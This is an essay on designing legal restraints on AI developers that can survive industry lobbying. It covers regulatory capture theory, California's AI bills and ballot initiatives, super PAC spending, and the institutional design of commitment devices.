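# Designing restraints on AI that survive industry lobbying

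## What regulatory capture is and where lobbying acts

A restraint on AI is a binding limit on what developers may train, deploy or sell. A law that forbids releasing a model above some level of danger is a restraint, but a company's promise not to release one isn't, because the company can withdraw it. Restraints cost developers money and slow their work, so developers have a reason to weaken them, both while a legislature debates them and for as long as they stay in force. When such an effort succeeds at the public's expense, economists and political scientists call the result regulatory capture.

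Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define regulatory capture as the consistent or repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry's, by the intent and action of the industry itself. This excludes much of what newspapers call capture. Lobbying alone does not qualify, because a company that warns a legislator about an unworkable clause may be right, and the public may gain from the correction. Honest mistakes by regulators do not qualify either. An inspectorate with four engineers will miss things even if it is independent of the industry, and its weakness counts as capture only where the industry worked to keep it weak.

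In a field as technical as AI, a regulator can also look captured when it is not. Nolan McCarty, a contributor to the same volume, argues that regulators of complex activities depend on industry for specialized information, so their decisions can lean toward industry even while they pursue the public interest. The public is sometimes still better off with such a regulator than with a ban or no rule at all.

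### Why the industry usually out-organizes the public

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with large stakes organize, while large groups with small stakes mostly don't, which is the reason to expect capture. In a hypothetical example, a safety rule costs five AI developers $100 million a year each and spares 300 million people an average of $3 a year in expected harm. The rule is worth having because its $900 million benefit exceeds its $500 million cost. But each developer could sensibly spend tens of millions to block it, while a citizen who posts one letter in its favor spends a good part of the $3 she would gain. She also gets the benefit whether or not she writes, whereas each developer knows that a campaign by only five companies may fail if it stays out.

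George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries typically acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. His main examples were occupational licensing and state limits on the weight of trucks.

Without qualification, the argument can't explain why food safety rules, deposit insurance and clean air laws exist, since all of them impose concentrated costs to provide diffuse benefits. Stigler's method was also flawed. He proposed to infer a regulation's purpose from its effects by looking for who gained. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's reply that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is virtually certain to find some.

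### Kinds of capture, and what would prove it

Carpenter and Moss treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the value of a regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture the public would do better to scrap the regulation or replace it wholesale. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the volume's conclusion, put this as an inequality. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs, *C* the loss due to capture, and *η* the net benefit a policy must deliver to be worth having. The uncaptured policy is worth having if *B* − *K* ≥ *η*. Capture is strong when

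*B* − *K* − *C* < *η*, or equivalently *C* > *B* − *K* − *η*.

With *B* = 10, *K* = 4 and *η* = 0, the regulation can lose up to 6 to industry influence and still be worth keeping. With *B* = 5, it can lose only 1. So a small concession can push a rule with a thin margin of benefit into strong capture, while a very valuable rule can remain worth keeping despite a lot of interference. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare.

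Moss and Carpenter also distinguish capture by its direction. Stigler worried about entry-barrier capture, in which established firms obtain rules that keep competitors out. Corrosive capture weakens rules or their enforcement so that the industry's costs fall. Moss and Carpenter think corrosive capture is probably now considerably more common. Deregulation may be a sensible remedy for a rule that only protects incumbents, but it would give a corrosive lobby what it asked for. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US government broke up the Minerals Management Service and replaced it with new agencies.

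To claim that capture has occurred, on Carpenter and Moss's standard, one must do three things:

- give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could defeat;
- show a shift in policy away from it and toward the industry's interest;
- show that the industry acted with intent to bring about the shift, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Few famous cases of regulatory capture are well supported by evidence. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission it had created would come to share the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it is only a prediction by an interested party. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast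 band, which suited existing stations, and later writers attributed the decision to the stations' quiet influence. David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the record and found essentially no evidence of that influence; listeners and manufacturers had wanted the same decision. Carpenter and Moss regard the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the US airline business, as the nearest thing to a proven American case, but even there they call the proof of industry action and intent elusive.

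*Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), Carpenter's own chapter in the volume, makes the general complaint that a correlation between what an industry wanted and what a regulator did may reflect representation, or a coincidence of interests, as easily as capture. The standard of proof is high, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it will miss some real cases. A historian needs a standard like that, but someone designing a restraint can use a lower one, because motive and opportunity justify a precaution even when they don't prove capture.

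The public interest is the hardest part to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests measuring it by the statute, so that capture means a departure from what the legislature enacted, in the industry's favor and under its influence. This test works well when an agency has departed from its statute, but badly for AI, where much of the lobbying takes place before any law is passed.

### Four points at which lobbying acts

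Lobbying can affect a restraint when a legislature enacts it, when officials write the detailed rules under it, when they enforce it, and when someone later tries to repeal it or pre-empt it (displace it with a weaker law from a higher level of government).

California's SB 1047 is the best-known AI case of lobbying at enactment. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in 2024 to regulate models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic, another leading AI developer, asked for amendments and got several. Wiener dropped a proposed state agency and limited the attorney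 general's power to sue over careless practices before any harm had happened. The legislature passed the narrower bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, objecting that it sorted models by size and cost and ignored where people would use them.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also written by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. It has no audit requirement, no shutdown duty and no general ban on dangerous releases. Unlike SB 1047, which was a restraint, SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law, and how much it restrains each developer depends on what that developer writes into its own framework.

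"Successful lobbying" is a safer description of this shift than "capture". The companies' opposition is on the public record, but some academics also opposed SB 1047, Newsom gave a reason that a disinterested person could hold, and there is no agreed account of what the public interest required. Carpenter and Moss think that weakening a rule through elected bodies is less likely to count as capture than weakening it inside an agency without voters' approval.

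Companies and their executives also spend money to influence who will vote on the next bill. In the 2026 midterm elections, most of this money went through two networks of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections provided they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, favors light federal regulation. Public First favors stricter rules and draws on Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei. According to NDTV Profit, Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, who lost a congressional primary in June after Leading the Future had spent $8 million against him and Public First $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*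 (Sledge, 2026), which used federal election records shortly before the vote, gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for that race and finds that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future won with 41 of its 48 candidates and Public First with 10 of its 17, but many of the 41 held safe seats, so the win rates are weak evidence of influence. By comparison, the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake spent $166 million and Elon Musk more than $445 million. Olson's theory would not predict that supporters of regulation could match the spending of its opponents in the industry. They did so largely with money from an AI developer and its circle, so their spending is not a good example of the diffuse public organizing itself.

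A bill's supporters also have to achieve more with that money than its opponents do, because the bill has to pass several stages and opponents need to stop it at only one. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate.

After a law passes, lobbying shifts to its details, which fewer people follow. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies helped to draft. According to the paper, the code became weaker at each stage until its protections for human rights were optional. Companies can also influence technical standards, because they can afford to send experts to every meeting of the bodies that set them.

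Poor enforcement can quietly weaken a strong law, and enforcement is also where people most easily mistake incapacity for capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed a grantmaker who recalled Facebook's racially targeted housing advertisements. The grantmaker said that rules against such advertisements had gone unenforced online for as long as ten years because enforcers neither understood what was happening nor had the staff to act. That failure was damaging, but it isn't capture without evidence that Facebook caused the incapacity.

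Pre-emption can undo many laws at once. In the 1990s and early 2000s two federal banking regulators, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the institutions they supervised. Carpenter and Moss give this as an example of how a national authority can corrode regulation without repealing it. State AI laws could be pre-empted in the same way, and Birhane and colleagues already list a presidential order against them among the signs of federal retreat from regulation.

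### What interviews and news counts can establish

Two groups of researchers have tried to map industry influence on AI policy. Wei and colleagues held 17 semi-structured interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. They spoke with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Each interviewee saw a list of channels of influence and said which mattered most in AI policy.

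| Channel of influence | Interviews naming it, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (framing the problem and the priorities) | 15 |
| Advocacy (lobbying, private meetings, hearings) | 13 |
| Academic capture (funding and steering research) | 10 |
| Information management (withholding or selecting facts) | 9 |
| Status (deference to executives and technical experts) | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
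| Procedural obstruction | 1 |
| Information overload | 1 |
| Private threats | 0 |

The interviewees disagreed about how much the revolving door, the movement of people between government and industry, had mattered so far. Most did not think US AI policy was captured at all. They mainly feared corrosive capture, which leaves weak rules or none.

These numbers record opinions. Fifteen mentions of agenda-setting show that informed people noticed it, perhaps with help from a printed list. They don't show that it changed any policy, or that it matters more than donations, which only four people named. The interviews are also dated. Wei and colleagues list federal pre-emption of state policy among the "governance structure" outcomes that capture can produce, and in early 2024 no interviewee thought the industry was pursuing outcomes of that kind. Interviewees would probably answer differently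 now.

Birhane and colleagues built a taxonomy of 27 capture mechanisms, ranging from lobbying and political contributions to "ethics washing", and applied it to 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a pool they had collected while following the subject. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Two people read each article, and the team recorded 249 instances of the mechanisms. The most common argument used to justify them was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 percent of the articles.

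The choice of articles strongly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the researchers' own collection but only 3 percent of the Reuters sample. The Reuters figure is not evidence that lobbying is rare, since news agencies seldom report private meetings. The labels were also hard to apply. Before discussion, the two readers agreed exactly on 21 articles and had no mechanism in common on 35. Many of the labels also describe conduct that falls well short of capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. For example, a company can break a privacy law without having influenced the regulator. Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, but they do provide a good list of places to look for it.

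### Whether safety rules protect incumbents

Many critics of AI regulation fear capture in Stigler's original sense, in which large developers capture the safety law itself. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers in a hurry to protect the public may expose it to a subtler and more lasting danger. Legislators know that they lack expertise. The dominant companies have it, but they also have a stake in the advice they give. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a plausible route to capture, in which a large company asks the government to write the company's existing practices into law. This would require little change from the company but oblige its competitors to catch up.

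AI developers could in principle use regulation against competitors, but evidence that they are doing so is thin. Only three of the 17 interviews touched on the idea, and in two of those the interviewee played it down. One said that developers had yet to commercialize their products successfully, which is a much weaker reason in 2026. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars, which still seems right for companies at the frontier, though less so for a small firm that adapts somebody else's model. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator partly because of the risk of capture, yet concedes that technology companies have been remarkably unlikely to lobby for protection from competition. Its greater concern is other groups with incomes to defend against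 AI, such as universities, hospitals, lawyers and media companies. That concern is fair, and a designer who guards only against AI developers will miss it.

Anthropic's support for SB 53 invites the charge of regulatory capture because the company already published a safety framework, so the law cost it less than it might have cost a rival without one. But the law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which exempts new entrants until they reach that size. A licensing scheme that required every developer to get approval before training a model would be far more open to the charge, especially if established companies had helped write the licensing conditions.

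## The case for binding policy in advance, and who designs the binding

Ballot initiatives, industry levies, statutory triggers and cooling-off periods are different legal instruments, but the same argument supports all of them:

1. Public attention to a danger rises, often after an accident or a scandal, and then fades.
2. The industry's attention does not fade.
3. While public attention is high, lawmakers can pass more than they could later defend.
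4. Some arrangements cost more to undo than to make.
5. So lawmakers should spend the brief period of attention on those arrangements.

A commitment device is an arrangement that makes a policy harder to reverse later. If the argument for binding policy in advance is right, a moderate limit on AI developers that lasts ten years may be worth more than a severe one that the next legislature repeals.

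### Whose attention fades

Journalists and activists can draw attention to a new problem for a while, and laws often pass during that time, according to Washington Monthly's *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020). *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter*, a study mainly of US state referendums, gives a simple reason why this attention fades. A subject reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, so interest will probably be lower afterwards, whatever voters think of the result.

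But this decline is the study's explanation for why policy changes persist. Once people on both sides stop thinking about a policy, nobody tries to repeal it. An ordinary law can then last without special protection, so the argument for commitment devices depends on the industry staying interested after everyone else has lost interest.

In *Insulating Agencies* (2010), the law professor Rachel Barkow gives good reasons to think it will. Companies can afford to watch an agency closely and challenge every decision that hurts them, and she cites a finding that businesses take part in federal rulemaking twice as much as public interest groups. Companies also contribute to campaigns, which gives them influence with the legislators who oversee the agency. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 1993 to 2001, recalled that its overseers in Congress constantly threatened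 to cut its budget if it pursued aggressive rules. Companies also have information the agency needs and can offer jobs its officials may want later.

Barkow limits her argument to issues where the pressure is one-sided. Where powerful groups oppose each other, as labor and management often do, she thinks other designs may fit better. AI policy is less one-sided than consumer safety, since Anthropic and those close to it have financed candidates who favor regulation. But a restraint meant to last shouldn't rely on that money, which depends on one company's view of its own interests.

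### Which reforms lasted

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happens to ambitious laws after they pass. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) describes the book's six case studies as reforms that serve the general public, have no powerful interest group behind them and often run against politicians' own incentives. A restraint on AI would fit that description.

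Several of the reforms did not last. Congress separated farm payments from crop prices in 1996 but brought price-linked payments back in 2002. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but later Congresses added new breaks. Airline deregulation did last: Congress freed fares and routes in 1978 and then closed the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled them, while the airlines rebuilt their networks around their new freedom. According to Princeton University Press's summary of *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik concludes that reforms last when they destroy the existing "policy subsystem" (the established group of committees, officials and lobbyists that ran the old policy) and reconfigure the politics around it.

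These cases support the claim that lawmakers can pass more reforms than they can defend. But we can't estimate how often reforms fail from six cases that one scholar chose, and the airline case is an awkward model for AI. Congress protected that reform by abolishing a regulator, whereas a restraint on AI usually needs to create one. The airlines' investment is still relevant to AI, because once companies have spent money on the assumption that a law will stay, some of them will lose out if it goes.

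Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, is the standard example of a law that created its own defenders. Patashnik and Zelizer recount that President Lyndon Johnson was confident seniors would mobilize to protect their benefits, and the program became a great political success. Some of its sponsors hoped it would lead to coverage for other groups, but it did not. The political scientist Stuart Kasdin reported in an interview with the Niskanen Center that programs last longer when they work through entitlements or the tax code. The referendum study, however, found no evidence that policies build support for themselves over time.

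The difference is probably that a Medicare patient knows what she would lose if the program were repealed, while someone whom a restraint saves from an AI accident never finds out. So the public is unlikely to defend an AI restraint as seniors defend Medicare. Auditors who would lose contracts might defend it, and so might developers who have already paid to comply and don't want their rivals excused. That would make the restraint more durable, but it would also mean that incumbents have a stake in it.

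### Rules against discretion

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave a reason to bind policy in advance that doesn't depend on lobbying. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) describes a flood plain where it would be best for society if nobody built houses. People would stay away if they believed the government would never build dams to protect them. But they can foresee that once enough houses stand there, building the dams will be the government's best remaining choice. So they build, and the government pays for the dams. The government acts sensibly at each step, but the result is worse than if a law had forbidden the houses.

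The mathematics isolates what a government misses when it decides late. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be what people do in two successive periods, let *π*₁ and *π*₂ be the policy in each, and let *S* be the social benefit, which depends on all four. People choose *x*₁ partly by predicting *π*₂. A government that waits until the second period takes *x*₁ as fixed and chooses *π*₂ so that

(∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*π*₂) + ∂*S*/∂*π*₂ = 0.

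A government that could commit itself at the start would add one more term to the left side before setting the sum to zero:

(∂*x*₁/∂*π*₂) [∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁)].

This term measures how the expected policy changes what people do beforehand. In the flood plain example, it captures the houses that people wouldn't build if they expected no flood protection. The two policies are the same only if this term is zero, either because expectations don't affect earlier behavior or because that behavior doesn't affect the outcome.

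Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* extends the idea to prudential regulation, the rules meant to keep banks sound. The idea applies just as easily to AI. If a developer expects that no government will withdraw a dangerous model once hospitals and millions of customers depend on it, the developer has a reason to release the model early and spread it widely. If the developer believes a ban will hold, it will change its plans before anyone has to enforce the ban.

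Kydland and Prescott's model is a weak foundation for the present argument because it includes no industry that could capture policymakers. They assume that everyone agrees on the social objective, and they say plainly that their policymakers are neither stupid nor evil. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the time-consistency problem arises even in a society of identical households with identical tastes. The model shows that commitment can have value, but not that a commitment will survive people who are paid to break it.

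Their practical advice is still useful. They recommend rules simple enough that anyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and institutions that make the rules slow to change except in an emergency. For monetary and fiscal policy, they suggest that new rules take effect only after a two-year delay. Such a delay would hold up a lobbyist's amendment, but also an urgent tightening of the rules.

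### Arrangements that are hard to undo

Lawmakers who can't supervise an agency forever can write procedures that limit what it may decide. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast developed this idea in a 1987 article, which Wikisum's *Administrative procedures as instruments of political control* summarizes. They compare the burden of proof for medicines and chemicals. A drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, whereas the original Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the government to show that a chemical was dangerous. An official who wanted to regulate strictly would therefore have found it much harder with chemicals than with medicines. Lawmakers writing an AI law must likewise choose whether the developer has to show that a model is safe enough to release or the regulator has to show that it isn't.

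The same three scholars explained in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989) why lawmakers would accept such limits on themselves. Each member of the coalition that passes a law, and the president, will later be tempted to push the agency away from what they agreed, but all of them can do better if none is free to do so.

Wiseman and Wright (2018), reassessing this account of Congress and its agencies, write that it had dominated the field for three decades. At least one direct test went against it. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined how the agency in charge of Medicare handled public comments after Congress restructured the fees that the program pays doctors. The agency responded more to physicians who expected to lose money than to the people the reform was supposed to help. Congress may still have influenced the agency by other means,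 according to the study. But a right to comment evidently doesn't help a reform's intended beneficiaries much when those who expect to lose have more reason to use it.

Structure may protect an agency better than procedure does. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design*, found that US agencies insulated from presidential control last longer than others. This is a correlation, and it may arise because Congress insulates the agencies it already values most. An agency can also survive for decades without doing much, so its lifespan is weak evidence that the public still benefits from it.

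Lawyers usually call an agency independent if the president can remove its head only for cause, such as neglect of duty. Barkow thinks this protection helps, but less than its reputation suggests. Presidential appointees stay for about two years on average, so vacancies come up anyway, and officials from the president's party tend to want what the president wants. The protection also doesn't stop companies from using Congress to influence the agency. She cites evidence that between 1947 and 1990 Congress used independent agencies more often when the other party held the presidency, which suggests that lawmakers were often guarding against a political rival rather than an industry.

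Barkow tells designers to consider features that administrative lawyers had neglected, including where an agency's money comes from, what qualifications its officials need, what jobs they may take afterwards, and how the agency relates to other federal agencies and the states. She adds political tools, such as the ability to publish information that embarrasses the powerful, or an official advocate for the public inside the agency. She argues that these features and tools are stronger checks on lopsided pressure than the traditional ones alone. Her evidence comes mainly from consumer protection. She recommends studying the consumer finance bureau, but Congress created it the year she wrote, so she could not yet report how its design had performed.

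### Opponents design the structure too

The political scientist Terry Moe denied that the designers of a restraint usually want it to work, which the argument has assumed so far. In a 1989 chapter, summarized in Wikisum's *The politics of bureaucratic structure*, he wrote that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective." A bill's supporters rarely have enough votes to pass it alone, and its opponents can offer votes in exchange for changes to the new agency. Because the opponents never wanted the agency, they ask for changes that will make it fail, such as divided authority, extra appeals, slow procedures, or placement in an unsympathetic department.

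The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 was one of his cases. Unions wanted the Labor Department to control workplace safety. They got a law that let the department set and enforce standards, but sent employers' appeals to a separate commission and put research in a different department.

An agency's supporters also damage it. They know they may lose the next election, so they write detailed requirements into the law that a hostile successor can't evade, but these also hamper a sympathetic one. Wikisum's *The politics of structural choice* identifies political uncertainty and compromise as the two forces in Moe's later chapter, where Moe argues against McCubbins, Noll and Weingast. Lawmakers may well write procedures to control an agency, as those three scholars held, but different lawmakers want to control it for opposite purposes.

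Industries sometimes seek such changes openly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *USDA Reorganization* describes how the farm lobby endorsed a reorganization of the US Department of Agriculture because it would make the department's bureaus more responsive to farmers. The foundation is a think tank with its own views on how government should work, so its account of the lobby's motives deserves some caution.

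A design can also fail without sabotage. The president can remove members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission only for cause, and the commission's founding law contained procedures meant to help consumers. Barkow reports that the industry ended up benefiting from those procedures, because the parties with the most resources are usually best placed to use any procedure.

Moe's objection is right about most legislation, I think it fair to conclude from these cases, but it doesn't follow that binding is pointless.

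Moss and Carpenter argue that a compromised agency can still be worth having if its capture is weak. Supporters of a restraint can also write the essential duty into the statute, which leaves less for an agency to decide. Barkow observes that no amount of pressure on officials can override a clear statutory standard unless the legislature changes it.

Supporters have reason to doubt that they could accept a flawed agency now and repair it later. Experience suggests that Congress may take a very long time to enact structural reforms, according to Bagley (2010) in *Agency Hygiene*, a reply to Barkow. Anything that makes a good arrangement hard to undo also makes a sabotaged one hard to fix. So a legislator who wants a restraint to work should sometimes refuse a concession on structure, even if that means giving up some substance, and should ask who will have the money to use each new procedure.

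### Binding mistakes, and binding by the industry

Commitment devices protect bad rules as well as good ones. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that legislators who act early on a new technology set rules before the questions are settled, and may lock in early designs. It also describes "ossification", in which rulemaking becomes so burdensome that agencies stop updating their rules and turn to informal guidance and enforcement, which the public finds harder to follow. Procedures that lawmakers add to protect a restraint could have the same effect.

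Companies can also bind policy in advance, as ride-hailing and delivery companies did in California with Proposition 22, a ballot initiative they wrote themselves. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how US agencies make rules, biases policy toward the status quo, according to *Political Origins of APA*. Such a bias helps whoever wrote the existing rules, but AI still has few binding rules, so there a general bias toward the status quo mostly helps developers.

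The public's advocates may need commitment devices more than industry does. Barkow cites de Figueiredo (2002), *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation*, which observes that electorally weak groups are more likely to insulate their policies. If a group expects to be in power often, it can defend its policies when the time comes. But an industry that expects to lose an election has the same motive to bind its successors.

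The danger of preserving mistakes is greater for AI than for airlines or farm payments, because developers replace their leading models within months. SB 1047's threshold of $100 million in training costs might have covered the most capable models in one year and missed equally dangerous models that cost less to train a few years later. A two-year delay before changing such a threshold would be hard to defend.

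It makes more sense to bind the parts of a law that go out of date slowly. These include who must prove that a model is safe, who pays the regulator, and whether inspectors may enter a developer's premises, none of which depends on the current generation of models. A regulator could adjust the technical thresholds, though lobbyists would then concentrate on them. One remedy is to let the regulator tighten the thresholds quickly but require published evidence and a waiting period before it loosens them. Overly strict thresholds would then last longer, so this remedy is more appealing where a harmful release is harder to reverse than a delayed product, as is clearly the case for AI systems whose weights anyone can download.

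*Law Proofing the Future* favors general law, such as liability for harm and the prohibition of fraud, which needs no new threshold for each technology. Such law ages well, but courts mostly apply it after someone has suffered harm, while restraints are meant to prevent certain harms.

### Independence between safeguards

Any commitment device can be broken, and legislatures have repealed statutory triggers that became inconvenient. A designer may therefore want several safeguards. To see when adding safeguards helps, suppose lobbying defeats any single one with probability 0.4.

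| Invented arrangement | Probability that lobbying defeats the restraint |
|---|---|
| One safeguard | 0.4 |
| Two independent safeguards, both of which must fall | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| Two safeguards that fall to the same vote | 0.4 |
| Two independent safeguards, where losing either is enough | 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64 |

The second safeguard cuts the risk of losing all protection from 0.4 to 0.16 if lobbyists have to win a separate, independent fight to remove it. If one vote can remove both safeguards, the second adds nothing, and neither would any others that the same vote could remove. Real cases usually fall in between, because the same companies fund both fights and the same election can change both outcomes. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two defeats, the probability that both safeguards fall is 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.28.

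As the last row of the table shows, lobbyists can defeat an audit requirement that works only if a regulator has money to read the audits by attacking either the requirement or the regulator's budget, so adding a safeguard of this kind weakens the restraint.

Independence between safeguards therefore matters more than their number. A state law that requires audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection contains three safeguards, but Congress could remove them all with one pre-emption statute. If state law and a large insurer's contracts each required audits, there would be only two safeguards, but the insurer's requirement could remain in force after Congress pre-empted the state law.

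## Ballot initiatives that go to a vote

A ballot initiative is a law or constitutional amendment that citizens propose by petition and voters decide. It is attractive as a commitment device because it bypasses the committees and the governor's desk, where opponents can stop an ordinary bill, and because in California the legislature cannot freely change what voters enact. About half of US states have some form of initiative. California's matters most for AI because most of the leading developers are based there.

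### From filing to the vote

The California Secretary of State's *Statewide Initiative Guide* (2017) describes the procedure, which runs as follows:

1. The sponsors write the text, which may cover only one subject, and send it to the attorney general with a $2,000 fee. They get the fee back if the measure qualifies.
2. The attorney general posts the text for 30 days of public comment. The sponsors may still amend it until five days after that period ends, provided they keep to the original subject.
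3. State finance officials have 50 days from filing to estimate the effect on public budgets. The attorney general then has 15 days to write an official title and summary, which must appear on every page that voters sign.
4. The sponsors have 180 days to collect signatures.
5. County officials check the signatures, either all of them or a random sample.
6. The secretary of state certifies the measure 131 days before a general election. Until then the sponsors may withdraw it.
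7. A simple majority of the votes cast on the measure passes it.

The legislature may hold hearings on an initiative, but it can't amend the text or keep it off the ballot.

In California, a proposed statute needs valid signatures equal to 5 percent of the votes cast for governor in the last election for that office, and a constitutional amendment needs 8 percent. Californians cast 10,933,009 votes for governor in 2022, so the California Secretary of State (2026) required 546,651 valid signatures for a statute on the November 2026 ballot and 874,641 for an amendment.

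Most proposed initiatives never reach a vote. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) counts 2,152 initiatives filed in California since the process began in 1911. Only 401 of them, or 19 percent, got enough signatures to reach the ballot. Voters passed 35 percent of those, which made about 140 laws, or 6.5 percent of all filings. A serious campaign has better odds than this, since anyone with $2,000 can file and many sponsors can't afford to pay people to gather signatures.

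Voters also decide two other kinds of measure. In a referendum, opponents of a law the legislature has just passed collect signatures to put it to a vote. They need as many signatures as a statutory initiative does but have only 90 days, and they can't challenge urgent laws, tax levies or the state's current spending. A legislative referral is a measure the legislature puts on the ballot, as it must with any constitutional amendment it proposes. The November 2026 ballot had nine initiatives and five referrals.

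A referendum can help an industry even if the industry loses the vote, because the law stays on hold until then. California banned most flavored tobacco in August 2020, and tobacco companies gathered enough signatures for a referendum. In November 2022, 63 percent of voters upheld the ban, but by then the companies had gained almost two more years of sales. AI developers could use a referendum to delay a restraint that the legislature passed, but not one that voters passed.

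### Who may change the law afterwards

Under California's constitution, reproduced in Justia's *California Constitution*, the legislature cannot amend or repeal an initiative statute without the voters' approval unless the initiative permits it. A sponsor therefore chooses how tightly to bind later legislatures, and the choices in four well-known measures differ widely. The Assembly has 80 members and the Senate has 40.

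| Measure | Condition for the legislature to amend it alone | Votes needed (Assembly, Senate) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 24 (2020, privacy) | Majority, and the change must further the measure's purpose | 41, 21 |
| Proposition 103 (1988, insurance) | Two-thirds, and the change must further its purposes | 54, 27 |
| Proposition 22 (2020, gig work) | Seven-eighths, and the change must further its purpose | 70, 35 |
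| Proposition 42 (2026, taxes) | None: it is a constitutional amendment, so voters must approve any change | n/a |

Under the seven-eighths rule, six senators can block an amendment that every other legislator supports. But the purpose condition may matter more than the vote threshold, because it gives opponents grounds to challenge a weakening amendment in court even after it has passed by a wide margin.

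These limits bind only the legislature. SCOCAblog's *How California lives with two legislatures* explains that the electorate has final authority, so a later initiative can repeal an earlier one by a simple majority. An industry with enough money can therefore put a repeal on the ballot.

### What campaign money buys

For a long time political scientists believed that money could defeat an initiative but couldn't do much to pass one. Elisabeth Gerber's *The Populist Paradox* (1999) is the best-known statement of this view. She surveyed interest groups and examined campaign finance records from 168 ballot campaigns in eight states. Economic groups such as insurers and tobacco companies had considerable success blocking other people's measures, but they rarely persuaded voters to pass measures that voters disliked. Citizen groups with broad support did better at passing new laws. If she was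 right that money does little to pass a measure, initiatives are a fairly safe tool for the public, since the industry can block a restraint but can't easily pass a law of its own.

Comparing spending with results can mislead because campaigns decide how much to spend after looking at the polls. In a hypothetical example, one initiative starts with 60 percent support, so its sponsors spend only $1 million, and it finishes at 58 percent. Another starts at 43 percent, so its sponsors spend $20 million, and it finishes at 49 percent. Anyone who compares only spending and final results will conclude that spending in favor of an initiative lowers its vote, even though the $20 million campaign gained six points.

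Thomas Stratmann tried to avoid this problem in *Is Spending More Potent For or Against a Proposition?* (2006). He studied California measures from 2000 to 2004, comparing parts of the state where television stations carried different amounts of advertising about the same measure. He found that supporters' advertising was at least as effective as opponents'. *Financing Direct Democracy* (2011), by John de Figueiredo, Chang Ho Ji and Thad Kousser, covered California measures from 1976 to 2004. They used instrumental variables, a statistical method meant to isolate differences in spending that are unrelated to a measure's prospects. Spending in favor substantially raised an initiative's chance of passing, and spending against lowered it. They concluded that the older finding arose because sponsors spend more when they expect to lose.

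Both studies rely on assumptions about why spending varied. Todd Rogers and Joel Middleton avoided this problem by running an experiment, reported in *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?* (2015). A political action committee in Oregon planned to mail voters its recommendations on the state's 2008 ballot measures. The program involved around 18 percent of Oregon households. Rogers and Middleton randomly assigned whole precincts to receive the mail or not, then compared the official returns. The mail raised the vote for measures it recommended and lowered the vote for those it opposed, mainly by changing how people voted rather than whether they voted. Their estimates suggest that two initiatives would have passed without the mail.

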